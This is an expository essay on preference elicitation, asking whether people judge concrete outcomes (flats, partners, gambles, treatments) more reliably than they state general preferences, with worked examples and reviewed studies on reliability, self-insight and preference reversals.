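# Whether people can judge concrete outcomes more reliably than they specify general preferences

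## What is being compared, and what would count as more reliable?

A person looking for a flat can tell a letting agent what they want in general terms, such as a low rent, a short commute and a quiet street, or they can view two flats and say which they would rather live in. Both are forms of *elicitation*, meaning any procedure for getting people to express their preferences, and both are widely used. Government analysts ask officials how much weight each aim of a policy should carry. Food researchers give people a series of olive oils and ask how much they like each one. Developers of AI systems train them on people's ratings of particular answers. People who struggle to say what they want in general can often pick the better of two options easily, but whether those choices deserve more trust than their general statements depends a good deal on what one means by trust.

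A *general preference statement* is what a person says they want across cases. It may be an objective ("keep my rent down"), an importance weight, a principle or a rule ("nothing above £1,200"). A *case judgment* is a rating, ranking or choice that a person makes about particular outcomes, whether they have experienced them or only read about them. A *scenario set* is the collection of cases that people judge.

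Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith (2018), in *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation*, drew a similar distinction in psychology. They call a person's liking for an attribute itself a "summarized" preference. A "functional" preference is the extent to which the level of the attribute predicts the person's liking across a set of particular things. The two can differ. Someone may enjoy sweet wines but enjoy dry ones more, so that their liking falls as sweetness rises even though they rate every sweet wine well. Similarly, an analyst can learn very little about how much quiet matters to someone from one favorable verdict on one quiet flat, and needs verdicts on several flats that differ in noise.

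### Words against behaviour, and producing against checking

Economists and psychologists often contrast stated preferences with revealed ones, that is, what people say with what they do. This is a different contrast, and it cuts across the one between generalities and cases:

| | In words | In behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Rent matters most to me" | Setting a property website to hide every flat above £1,200 |
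| Particular case | Rating flat B 8 out of 10 | Signing the lease on flat B |

Ledgerwood and colleagues avoid the terms "stated" and "revealed" preference because "stated" refers to one way of measuring a preference, and behavioural economists often use "revealed preference" to mean simply behaviour. A study in which people fail to do what they said they would do does not by itself show that general statements are unreliable, since what they said may have been a judgment about a particular case. For example, a person who rates flat B above flat A and then rents A has contradicted a judgment about two specific flats.

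Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, but this lends little support to the idea that people judge cases more reliably than they state general preferences. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check, but its rules determine in advance what a correct grid is. Nothing comparable determines in advance that flat B is better than flat A for a particular person, and the purpose of asking is to find that out. Stating a general preference, such as that rent counts for half of the decision, also doesn't produce a flat the way filling in a sudoku produces a grid. The ease of checking grids and proofs may still be part of why judging by cases sounds so reliable.

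### The additive value model

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when their aims conflict, usually connect the general to the particular with an additive value model:

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i, such as a rent of £1,000. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score, typically from 0 to 100. The *attribute weight* wᵢ is how much the attribute counts in the overall value, and the weights add up to 1.

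The Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), presents this sum to British civil servants as the standard form, on the condition that the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. Suppose a person would work from home if the commute were long, and would therefore pay much more for quiet in a distant flat than in a central one. No single weight for quiet can represent that preference. In practice, the warning sign is that a person declines to answer and says "it depends", and the guide tells analysts not to dismiss such reluctance.

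In an invented example, a person compares two flats on rent, commute and quiet. Rent scores run from 0 at £1,400 a month to 100 at £900, and commute scores run from 0 at 60 minutes to 100 at 10 minutes. The person scores quiet by ear. When asked for weights, they give 0.5 to rent, 0.3 to commute and 0.2 to quiet.

| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | £1,000: score 80 | £1,200: score 40 |
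| Commute | 0.3 | 40 minutes: score 40 | 35 minutes: score 50 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | above a bus route: score 30 | above gardens: score 90 |
| Weighted total | | 40 + 12 + 6 = **58** | 20 + 15 + 18 = **53** |

Flat A wins by five points. The person looks round both and picks B.

### Two ways to get the weights

The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are *stated weights*, which means the person reported them. The Government Analysis Function rejects the obvious question for eliciting weights, "how important is rent to you?", as invalid. People tend to respond to the name of the attribute, and rent sounds important even when it varies little between the options. If every flat on the list cost between £1,000 and £1,050, rent should hardly affect the choice, but a weight of 0.5 would let a £50 difference outweigh an awful commute.

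The guide recommends swing weighting, in which the analyst asks about the change from the worst level to the best on each attribute. The person might imagine a flat that is worst on everything, say which one improvement they would make first, and then rate the other improvements against it. They are still stating weights, but they do so by thinking about options that are almost concrete cases, so the two kinds of elicitation are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

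Once the swings are known, a person's stated weights also imply how much they would pay for each improvement. In the example, the full swing in rent is £500 a month and is worth 50 points, so each point is worth £10 a month. Flat B's extra quiet is worth 12 points, or £120, and its shorter commute is worth 3 points, or £30. Together they are worth £150 a month, but B costs £200 more. Someone who says "half for rent, a fifth for quiet" has probably never considered whether they would pay £120 a month to avoid the noise of the buses.

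The other route starts from the cases. An analyst asks the person to give each of fifteen flats an overall mark, then looks for the weights that produce weighted sums closest to those marks, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps. These are called *inferred weights*. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* compared the routes in a laboratory. Its five methods included regressions on ten and on fifteen overall assessments, and direct questions about trade-offs. Analysts are still developing the inferring route. In *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024), an expert compares whole alternatives in two opposite directions, and an optimisation model then finds the additive value function that best fits the answers. A further calculation measures how consistent the answers were.

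Inferring someone's weights from their choices takes many cases. Choosing B over A shows only that 40w₁ is less than 10w₂ + 60w₃, which very many sets of weights satisfy. Ledgerwood and colleagues say that estimating a slope (how liking changes with an attribute) generally takes two to three times as many observations as estimating an average. The mix of scenarios matters as much as their number. If all the quiet flats are also expensive, no number of judgments will separate a taste for quiet from an indifference to rent.

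### Why the person might pick flat B anyway

The stated weights may be wrong, though not necessarily by much. Moving a tenth of the total weight from rent to quiet gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which swaps the totals to 53 for A and 58 for B. On this reading, the person always cared more about quiet than they said, and the choice revealed the mistake. People usually mean this when they say that cases are more reliable than generalities.

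But the list of attributes may be too short. Suppose flat A is gloomy and scores 20 for light, flat B scores 80, and light deserves a weight of 0.1, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. The totals become 54.2 for A and 55.7 for B, so B wins although the person was right about the relative weight of everything they mentioned. The extra attribute may be one that the person added. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people faced with a bare survey question add features to make it real enough to answer, while people faced with a rich real choice neglect features to make it manageable. In both cases, they may evaluate a different offer from the one they were given.

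Alternatively, the general statement may be right and the choice mistaken. The person may be close to indifferent and would have picked A on another day. Or they may have been swayed by something they would call irrelevant, such as seeing B straight after a dreadful third flat, or the sun coming out.

A single choice is not enough to distinguish these explanations. An analyst who automatically adjusts the weights to fit the choice assumes that the judgment of the case was right, which is the claim in question.

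### Four standards of reliability

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely people's answers to the same question agree on two occasions, usually measured as a correlation. Correlation ignores a uniform shift, so if someone rates ten flats and then rates each one ten points higher three weeks later, the correlation is still 1. Reliability also depends on the form of the question. The Government Analysis Function warns that direct ratings of strength of preference have limited repeatability, whereas people tend to repeat their rank orders closely.

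*Predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts choices that the analyst did not use to build it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described the general procedure for psychological tests: give people the test, obtain an independent measure of what it is meant to predict from the same people, and compute the correlation. Independence is essential because three freely fitted weights will normally reproduce a person's marks for three flats exactly, even if those marks were random.

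*Invariance* requires that a preference stay the same when only the wording or the method of the question changes. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic distinguishes description invariance (the same options in other words) from procedure invariance (the same options with another kind of response). He compares procedure invariance to weighing, where the same object turns out heavier whether two objects are compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. A person who chooses flat B over flat A but would offer a higher rent for A violates procedure invariance.

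*Coverage* is the share of the outcomes that matter, weighted by importance, that an elicitation takes into account. If everything that will matter over a three-year lease adds up to 100 points of importance, and a list of rent, commute and quiet accounts for 80 of them, the list's coverage is 0.8. The total is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing what the list omits. Judgments of specific cases can omit things as easily as lists can. Someone who views twelve homes on dry days may not consider flood risk in any of the twelve judgments, whereas the single rule "nothing on the flood plain" would cover it, provided that the person thinks of the rule.

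A method can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Someone who has told friends for years that rent is half the decision will give it a weight of 0.5 every time an analyst asks, but may never have chosen a flat that way. Someone who tends to favour the last flat they see will repeat their choices as long as the agent keeps the same order, and an analyst could predict those choices very well, but they would fail invariance as soon as the order changed. A person's individual marks may be inconsistent while the weights fitted to forty of them predict well, because the inconsistencies partly cancel out. And a method could be steady, predictive and invariant across a hundred ordinary flats without ever covering the risk of fire.

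The steadiness of a measure limits how well it can predict. If the errors are random and unrelated, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its test-retest correlation. Answers that correlate at 0.49 across two occasions can therefore correlate at no more than 0.7 with later choices, and the actual correlation may be much lower.

### No record of true preferences

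These standards are all indirect, because there is no more accurate measure of preferences to check them against. Behaviour can't serve as one, since actions also reflect inattention, misinformation and passivity. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. At four companies the paper describes, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The enrolment method is unlikely to have changed the employees' interests. The paper reviews six methods of inferring normative preferences from behaviour and calls none of them ideal.

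People may also have no complete set of preferences to recover. Slovic illustrates this with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might report their values as best they can, perhaps with bias, or simply know them, or form them while answering. A preference formed while answering, rather than retrieved from memory, is called a *constructed preference*. Experiments in which people reverse their preferences when the type of question changes have persuaded many psychologists that constructed preferences are common when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

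Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995), however, argue in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences* that the reversals may occur because people change their strategies or their weights from one task to the next, while their underlying values stay constant. If so, the right model could still recover those values from answers that look unstable.

If the constructive view is even partly right, though, we can't assume that a case judgment is the true preference and use it to check a general statement. Slovic notes that when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, calling the second gamble "overpriced" does not imply that the choice was the true preference. Both answers are products of a procedure, so the sensible comparison is between procedures. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, treat measurement as closer to architecture than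 to archaeology, and call for a "building code" that takes account of whether the purpose is design or prediction. For example, a property website forecasting next week's enquiries should allow for people's tendency to favour the last flat they saw, while someone choosing a flat to live in for three years would do better to remove that bias.

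## How well do people know their own general preferences?

Before doing any sums, the person choosing between flats A and B had to name the attributes that mattered and say how much each one counted. Naming the attributes may be a bigger problem than weighting them.

### Objectives that people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can name what matters to them in a real decision. In the first of three studies, 62 MBA students wrote down every objective they thought relevant to choosing a business school. They then saw a list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. Finally, they matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match counted as an omission.

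The second study repeated this with 70 executive MBA students and a slightly longer list. The third involved 28 students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| | Objectives ticked | Already listed | Left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, study 1 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
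| Business school, study 2 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Internship, study 3 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

On average, students left out slightly more than half of what they later said was relevant, and a week of reflection didn't produce noticeably fuller lists.

Students also omitted objectives they considered important. In the first study, 71% failed to list at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% missed the top one. In the second, the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that students would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. The figures rose to 79% and 35%. In the internship study, students rated importance from 1 to 9, and the objectives they had listed averaged 7.4, compared with 6.8 for those they had left out. If we weight the objectives by these averages and assume the ticked objectives were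 everything that mattered, the students' own lists covered roughly 48% of the total importance.

Students don't seem to have ticked extra objectives just to look thorough. In the internship study, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and students rated it only 2.9, so they weren't just calling everything important. Lack of effort at the start doesn't seem to explain the omissions either. If it did, the students with the shortest lists should have left out the most, and the first study showed no such pattern.

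A careful designer might worry more about overlap between items on the list. The internship list included enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs and working at a respected company, and a student who wrote only "good for my career" has arguably covered all three.

The matching procedure partly deals with this overlap, because a student could match one entry to several items. Bond and colleagues think students matched too generously, if anything. For example, one student equated having multicultural coworkers with having opportunities to interact with senior managers. Still, the number of omissions depends on how finely the researchers divided their list. Some students may also have formed an objective only when they read the list, rather than recognising one they already held.

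The same thing happened in a company with far more at stake. In 1995, Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new firm formed from about a dozen acquisitions, work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Their combined answers contained 39 specific objectives, and they agreed as a group that these represented what the firm wanted. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half.

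This is strong evidence that people leave out many of their objectives when they list them unaided, but weaker evidence that they do better by judging concrete cases. The students recognised their missing objectives on a list of general objectives, and nobody showed them a particular school or internship. The researchers also did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

### Reporting weights and recognising them

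Even someone who remembers every attribute may misjudge how much each one affects their judgments. Researchers study this self-insight by comparing the weights people state with the weights inferred from their judgments. Typically, a person judges several dozen cases described by the same few facts, then divides 100 points among the facts according to how much each one influenced their judgments.

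In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons between the weights people say they give to facts and the weights inferred from their judgments. They reported that people regularly overestimate their reliance on minor facts and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. For example, a landlord might divide 100 points among five facts about prospective tenants as 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, when the weights inferred from their verdicts are 65, 25, 10, 0 and 0. The landlord believes all five facts matter, but an analyst could predict most of the verdicts from the first two, income and references.

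Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They said that people asked about those processes answer from a plausible theory of what would influence a person. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had affected them. If people use the same kind of theory to say how much weight they give each factor in a decision, a stranger with the same background could state those weights about as accurately.

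Reilly and Doherty, in papers from 1989 and 1992, replied that people might know how they decide but have trouble reporting it. They also calculated weights from people's judgments, but then asked each person to pick out their own weight profile from a set that included other people's. Many more succeeded than guessing would explain. Knowing roughly how one decides is a different skill from expressing it as numbers that add up to 100.

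Recognition is a lenient test, though. Someone who remembers ignoring an attribute that everyone else used could pick out their own profile while knowing little about the rest of it. Recognition is also of limited use to an analyst who wants to avoid collecting case judgments, because the recognised profile comes from those judgments.

Inferred weights are also an imperfect standard for testing how well people know their preferences. If the tenants with high incomes also have the best references, we can't tell from the landlord's verdicts how much weight each factor gets, as with the flats that were both quiet and expensive. The landlord may then appear to lack insight even if their stated weights are accurate.

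### What people want in a partner

Researchers have also checked people's descriptions of their own attitude to risk, their stated priorities for AI responses, and what they say they want in a romantic partner. Few people have spent years thinking about how they would weigh facts about hypothetical tenants, but many have firm ideas about what they want in a partner. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable each of 35 traits was in an ideal partner. People in relationships also rated their partner on those traits, and single people rated whoever they would most like to be with. Everyone answered questions about their romantic feelings for the person they rated.

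A simple way to score the match is to correlate each participant's 35 ideals with their 35 ratings of the real person, then check whether participants with higher correlations have stronger romantic feelings. The effect on this measure was 0.37, so a participant one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average in matching was typically 0.37 standard deviations above average in romantic feeling. But almost everyone wants a partner who is loyal and honest and isn't careless, so participants who think well of their partner will seem to have found a close match whatever their own tastes.

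Eastwick and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the sample's average from each rating before calculating the correlations. The average ideal for religiousness, for instance, was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 11. A participant who rates it 9 wants a religious partner more than most participants do, and this preference adds to their match only if their partner also seems more religious than most. With this correction, the effect fell to 0.19.

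The researchers then added a second measure to the same calculation, which was how closely the real person resembled the average participant's ideal. The effect of matching a participant's distinctive tastes fell to 0.11, while the effect of resembling the average ideal was 0.34. What people in general say they want was therefore about three times as informative about a participant's feelings as what was distinctive in that participant's own answers.

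Stated preferences for single traits predicted romantic evaluations even less well. People who said they cared more about a trait responded to it only slightly more strongly. On average, a partner who was one standard deviation higher on a trait received a romantic evaluation 0.27 standard deviations higher. The figure was about 0.31 among participants whose stated ideal for the trait was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.23 among those one standard deviation below. A study would need about 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

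The effect varied around the average. It was 0.13 for religiousness and 0.07 for extraversion, but zero for a group of traits related to warmth, such as being considerate and understanding. Stated preferences seem to be most informative where tastes differ. Nearly everyone wants a considerate partner, so hearing that someone does tells a matchmaker very little.

The researchers also compared how highly participants rated each trait in an ideal partner with how strongly the trait went with their feelings about the real person. Across the 35 traits the two rankings broadly agreed, but there were some large gaps:

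| Trait | Rank by stated desirability | Rank by link with romantic feeling |
|---|---|---|
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |

Among heterosexual participants, men emphasized attractiveness more than women did when describing an ideal partner, and women emphasized earning potential more than men did. Neither difference appeared in their responses to real people. Attractiveness had an effect of 0.46 on men's romantic evaluations and 0.45 on women's, and earning potential had an effect of 0.27 on men's and 0.28 on women's.

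People may know their own tastes better than these results suggest. Participants supplied both the trait ratings and the romantic evaluations, and being in love may well lead someone to rate their partner's smell more highly. This could explain part of the gap for the traits at the top of the table. Many participants had also chosen the partner they were rating. If a devout person never dates atheists, their stated preference has already influenced which partner they rate in the study. Participants' ideals correlated with their partners' traits, at 0.33 on average and 0.57 for religiousness, but the researchers warn that such correlations have many other possible explanations, including people adjusting their ideals to suit their partner.

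Participants may also have differed little in their tastes. Because they rated three other acquaintances as well, the researchers could estimate how much people differ in the weight they give each trait. For a typical trait, these differences accounted for only about 3% of the variation in romantic evaluations. If most people respond to humour in much the same way, even perfect self-knowledge about humour would add little to a forecast.

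In another American sample, participants described their ideals and then evaluated a particular person about three and a half months later. Among the 189 who had been single and had since found a partner, the corrected matching effect was 0.24, the same as among people who had been with one partner throughout. Among the 687 who were still single, it was 0.01, so their earlier ideals had no detectable bearing on their feelings about the person they most wanted. The researchers suggest that rejections in the meantime may have changed these people's ideals, or that people see a desired partner in light of their ideals only when something has recently reminded them of those ideals. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

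### How a general liking forms

Experimenters cannot reconstruct how someone came to like humour or ambition, so psychologists have studied how general likings form by inventing attributes. In *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019) gave participants manipulated information about how strongly a new attribute went with their own liking for a set of targets. Participants then inferred how much they liked the attribute in general. Their answers followed the information closely when the targets varied on only one attribute, but less closely when there was a second new attribute. Participants also reported liking the attribute more when the targets had more of it on average, regardless of how strongly it went with their liking for the targets. By analogy, someone who has viewed mostly quiet flats might overstate how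 much they care about quiet.

da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarized Attribute Preferences Have Unique Antecedents and Consequences*, let participants respond to real faces. Each participant saw 24 photographs of women, with a score from 0 to 100 for a characteristic called "Reditry". This was really babyfacedness, but the researchers hid the fact so that nobody would arrive with an opinion. Participants rated their romantic interest in each woman, then said how much they liked Reditry in a partner. One group saw faces that earlier raters had found fairly likeable, and the other saw less likeable faces. The researchers chose the two sets so that Reditry went with likeability to the same modest extent in both.

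Participants' own ratings of the faces rose with Reditry (the study's name for babyfacedness) about equally in the two groups. But when participants rated their general liking for Reditry from −4 to 4, the group that saw more likeable faces averaged 0.18 and the other group −0.89. A second study used men's faces, whose likeability had little to do with babyfacedness, and found a smaller gap in the same direction (−0.34 against −1.00).

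People make a similar mistake about cause and effect. When most bacteria survive in a series of trials, people tend to think a chemical helped them survive, even if it made no more difference than in a series where most bacteria died. Participants likewise seem to have attributed some of the faces' general appeal to Reditry. Across the studies that used Reditry, the correlation between what participants said about the attribute and how it affected their liking was only 0.12. The correlations for familiar attributes were also low, at 0.18 for intelligence and 0.08 for confidence.

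People's general preferences can also change while they are making a choice. *The Elasticity of Preferences* describes experiments in which, as people made a decision, their preferences for attributes shifted to support the option they were coming to favour. Six to eight weeks later, the preferences had returned to near their original levels, and they shifted again when people repeated the task. If an analyst asks someone halfway through a flat search how much each attribute matters, the answers may therefore already favour the leading flat.

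People's general statements about their preferences can predict some things well, even when they summarize experience poorly. In the second Reditry study, participants considered joining a dating website whose members were all in the top 30% for Reditry. Their stated liking for Reditry correlated at 0.53 with their interest in the site. How much Reditry had actually raised their liking for the faces correlated at only 0.10 with that interest, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The shared wording probably accounts for some of the difference, since people who have just said they like Reditry would find it hard to then say they dislike a website full of it.

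Later studies in the series compared websites that participants only read about with websites they could sample by looking at photographs of members. Stated likings predicted whether people would join a site from its description, while the likings implied by their ratings of individual faces predicted which site they would join after sampling. Which measure is more valid therefore depends on whether the person will have experienced the options before choosing. *Experiences of liking versus ideas about liking* proposes that general ideas about liking help people to think beyond the here and now.

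People's beliefs about their general preferences affect which options they consider, and a comparison of ratings can miss this effect. Someone who believes that they need a quiet street will set the property website to hide flats on noisy ones. They may be wrong about how much noise bothers them, but they will never view the flats where they could have found that out.

### General goals and specific treatments

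Doctors sometimes have to act on preferences that a patient stated in advance. An *advance directive* is a document in which a person says what medical care they would want if they became unable to decide. It may include a general goal, such as prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable, or choices about specific treatments in particular conditions, such as whether to accept a ventilator while in a coma.

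Schneiderman and colleagues (1992) found that seriously ill patients' general instructions were a poor guide to the same patients' preferences about specific life-sustaining treatments. Fischer and colleagues (1997) also examined whether people's goals of care can predict their preferences for particular interventions. In this kind of comparison, the same person states both the goal and the treatment choices, so a misreading by a relative or doctor cannot explain a mismatch.

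People who know their own values may still make treatment choices that seem to conflict with their general goals. The same goal can often support either accepting or refusing a treatment. A patient who wants comfort above all might accept antibiotics because an untreated infection is miserable, or refuse them because they could prolong a painful illness. Patients may also misunderstand what a treatment involves. Someone who values independence might refuse a ventilator because they mistakenly believe that nobody ever comes off one. In that case, their general goal may be a better guide to what they want than their refusal.

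Some specific treatment choices also change over time. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences tended to be more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illness, and refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than requests for it. Even a perfectly accurate statement of goals could not predict every treatment choice if some patients would answer the same question differently a few months later.

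## How consistent are people's judgments of particular cases?

When patients change their minds about a treatment within a few months, their judgment of the particular case may have shifted while their general goal stayed the same. The strongest evidence that this happens widely comes from research on attitudes to risk. Some researchers ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. Others ask people to make particular choices, such as between a sure £5 and an even chance of £12, and calculate their attitude to risk from those choices. If people judge cases more steadily than they describe themselves, their lottery choices should be more consistent over time than their self-descriptions.

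People's choices in behavioural tasks, such as lotteries, are much less consistent than their descriptions of their own willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents in long-running surveys. They estimated a reliability of 0.25 for the tasks and 0.61 for the self-descriptions. Questions about how often people do risky things averaged 0.60, but ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

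The researchers estimated these figures with a model of how the correlation between two sets of answers falls over time:

r(t) = rel × (change × (stabchᵗ − 1) + 1)

Here r(t) is the correlation between answers given t years apart, and rel is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. "Change" is the part of that reliable share that comes from things that change, such as income or health, and stabch is how much those influences persist from one year to the next.

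Suppose that rel is 0.6, change is 0.5 and stabch is 0.8. After five years, 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, so the correlation is 0.6 × (0.5 × (0.33 − 1) + 1), or about 0.40. With no gap between surveys, the correlation equals rel. The rel estimate of 0.25 for behavioural tasks therefore means that about three-quarters of the variation in people's scores is random error, not change in their attitudes between surveys.

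The behavioural tasks supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations in the analysis, and nearly all the tasks were about money, so people may well judge flats or medical treatments more consistently. But the gap between these tasks and self-descriptions is too large to attribute to chance, since the model's 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.34 for behavioural tasks and 0.52 to 0.70 for self-descriptions.

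### Steady answers and accurate ones

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, since people can describe themselves as cautious for years without acting that way. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that few studies have tested how well measures of risk preference predict outcomes such as hospital visits or arrests.

The measures also correlate only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average across all pairs. The average was 0.41 between two self-descriptions and 0.20 between two behavioural tasks, but only around 0.1 or lower between measures of different types. Random error can't explain all of this, because a measure with a reliability of 0.61 and another with 0.25 could still correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, if they measured the same thing. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

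*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern among 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing 39 measures. Correlations between the behavioural measures averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the self-descriptions. The researchers also ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural measures, these averages were spread almost as they would have been if the rankings were random.

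Frey and colleagues then calculated a general risk score from what the measures had in common. This score was highly reliable among the 109 participants who returned six months later, but it explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural measures. General statements about risk seem to reflect something stable about a person that lottery choices barely measure.

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people answering general questions can combine many episodes from memory, whereas a behavioural task needs numerous trials to collect comparable evidence. This may partly explain the advantage of general questions, because studies would be comparing lottery choices made in a single session with choices remembered from many years.

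### Steady people and unsteady rankings

These reliability figures do not say how often a person changed an answer. They are based on correlations between people's scores, which depend on how much people differ from each other as well as on how steady each of them is:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose that people rate how much street noise would bother them, and that each person's ratings vary between occasions with a standard deviation of about 5 points, giving an error variance of 25. If people's underlying attitudes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 ÷ (225 + 25), or 0.90. If nearly everyone dislikes noise about equally, and the standard deviation is only 3 points, the reliability is 9 ÷ (9 + 25), or 0.26. Reliability is lower in the second case because people differ less from one another, even though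 each person's ratings are just as steady.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) call a version of this problem "the reliability paradox". A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Most find it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red". As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, experimenters can easily demonstrate this effect in a small group, but a person's score for its size often has low test-retest reliability.

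It isn't clear how much of the 0.25 for behavioural tasks comes from people differing little from one another. A bank that wants to identify its most cautious clients needs a reliable ranking either way, but someone choosing a flat for themselves only needs their own judgments to be consistent.

### Averaging over many judgments

If the errors in a person's judgments are random and independent, averaging several judgments makes them partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judgments, where r is the reliability of one:

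reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single judgment has a reliability of 0.3, then 0.3 of its variance comes from lasting differences between people and 0.7 from error. When ten such judgments are added up, the lasting part is the same each time, so its variance grows a hundredfold, from 0.3 to 30. The errors are unrelated, so their variance grows only tenfold, from 0.7 to 7. The reliability of the total, and therefore of the average, is 30 ÷ 37, or 0.81.

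| Number of judgments | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

The best argument for trusting a collection of case judgments when single ones are unreliable is that errors can average out across them. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than measures with one. Scoring a flat on each attribute and adding up the scores can also average out some error.

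However, most of the behavioural measures in their analysis already combined many trials, so 0.25 is roughly the figure after averaging. Raising a measure from 0.25 to 0.8 would take twelve times as many trials, according to the formula. A researcher who had used 20 lottery choices would need 240, and participants would have to pay attention throughout.

The errors also have to be independent. Someone in a gloomy mood may choose cautiously all afternoon, so another fifty choices that afternoon will mostly measure the mood more precisely. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, more than 250 people completed a set of cognitive tasks over several days. Reliability improved with more trials, but the researchers concluded that a stable measure of a person may take more than one session.

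### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Averaging can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The best-known example is the mismatch between choosing gambles and pricing them, called a preference reversal. Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, using pairs of gambles like this one:

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
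|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, once in 12 | gain of 9 chips |
| $ bet | 79 chips, twice in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | gain of 9 chips |

Players first chose between the bets, then gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the $ bet. Among players who had chosen the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet. Carelessness should have produced the opposite inconsistency about as often, but at most about 11% of those who chose the $ bet put a higher price on the P bet.

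This kind of inconsistency can lose people money. Someone might prefer the P bet but value it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14. An experimenter could then sell them the $ bet for 14 chips, swap it for the P bet, which they prefer, and buy the P bet back for 8. The person would have lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this to some of the people who persisted in the pattern.

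When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and adjust downwards too little. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and his colleagues tested the idea that people give more weight to money prizes when the answer is also an amount of money. When they replaced the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

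Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also tested whether people's choices were circular. They offered people a cash sum between their prices for the two bets, say 11 chips in the example above. Someone who prices the $ bet at 14 chips but prefers 11 chips to the bet has contradicted their own price. Discrepancies between prices and choices accounted for 90% of the reversals, and circular choices for the remaining 10%.

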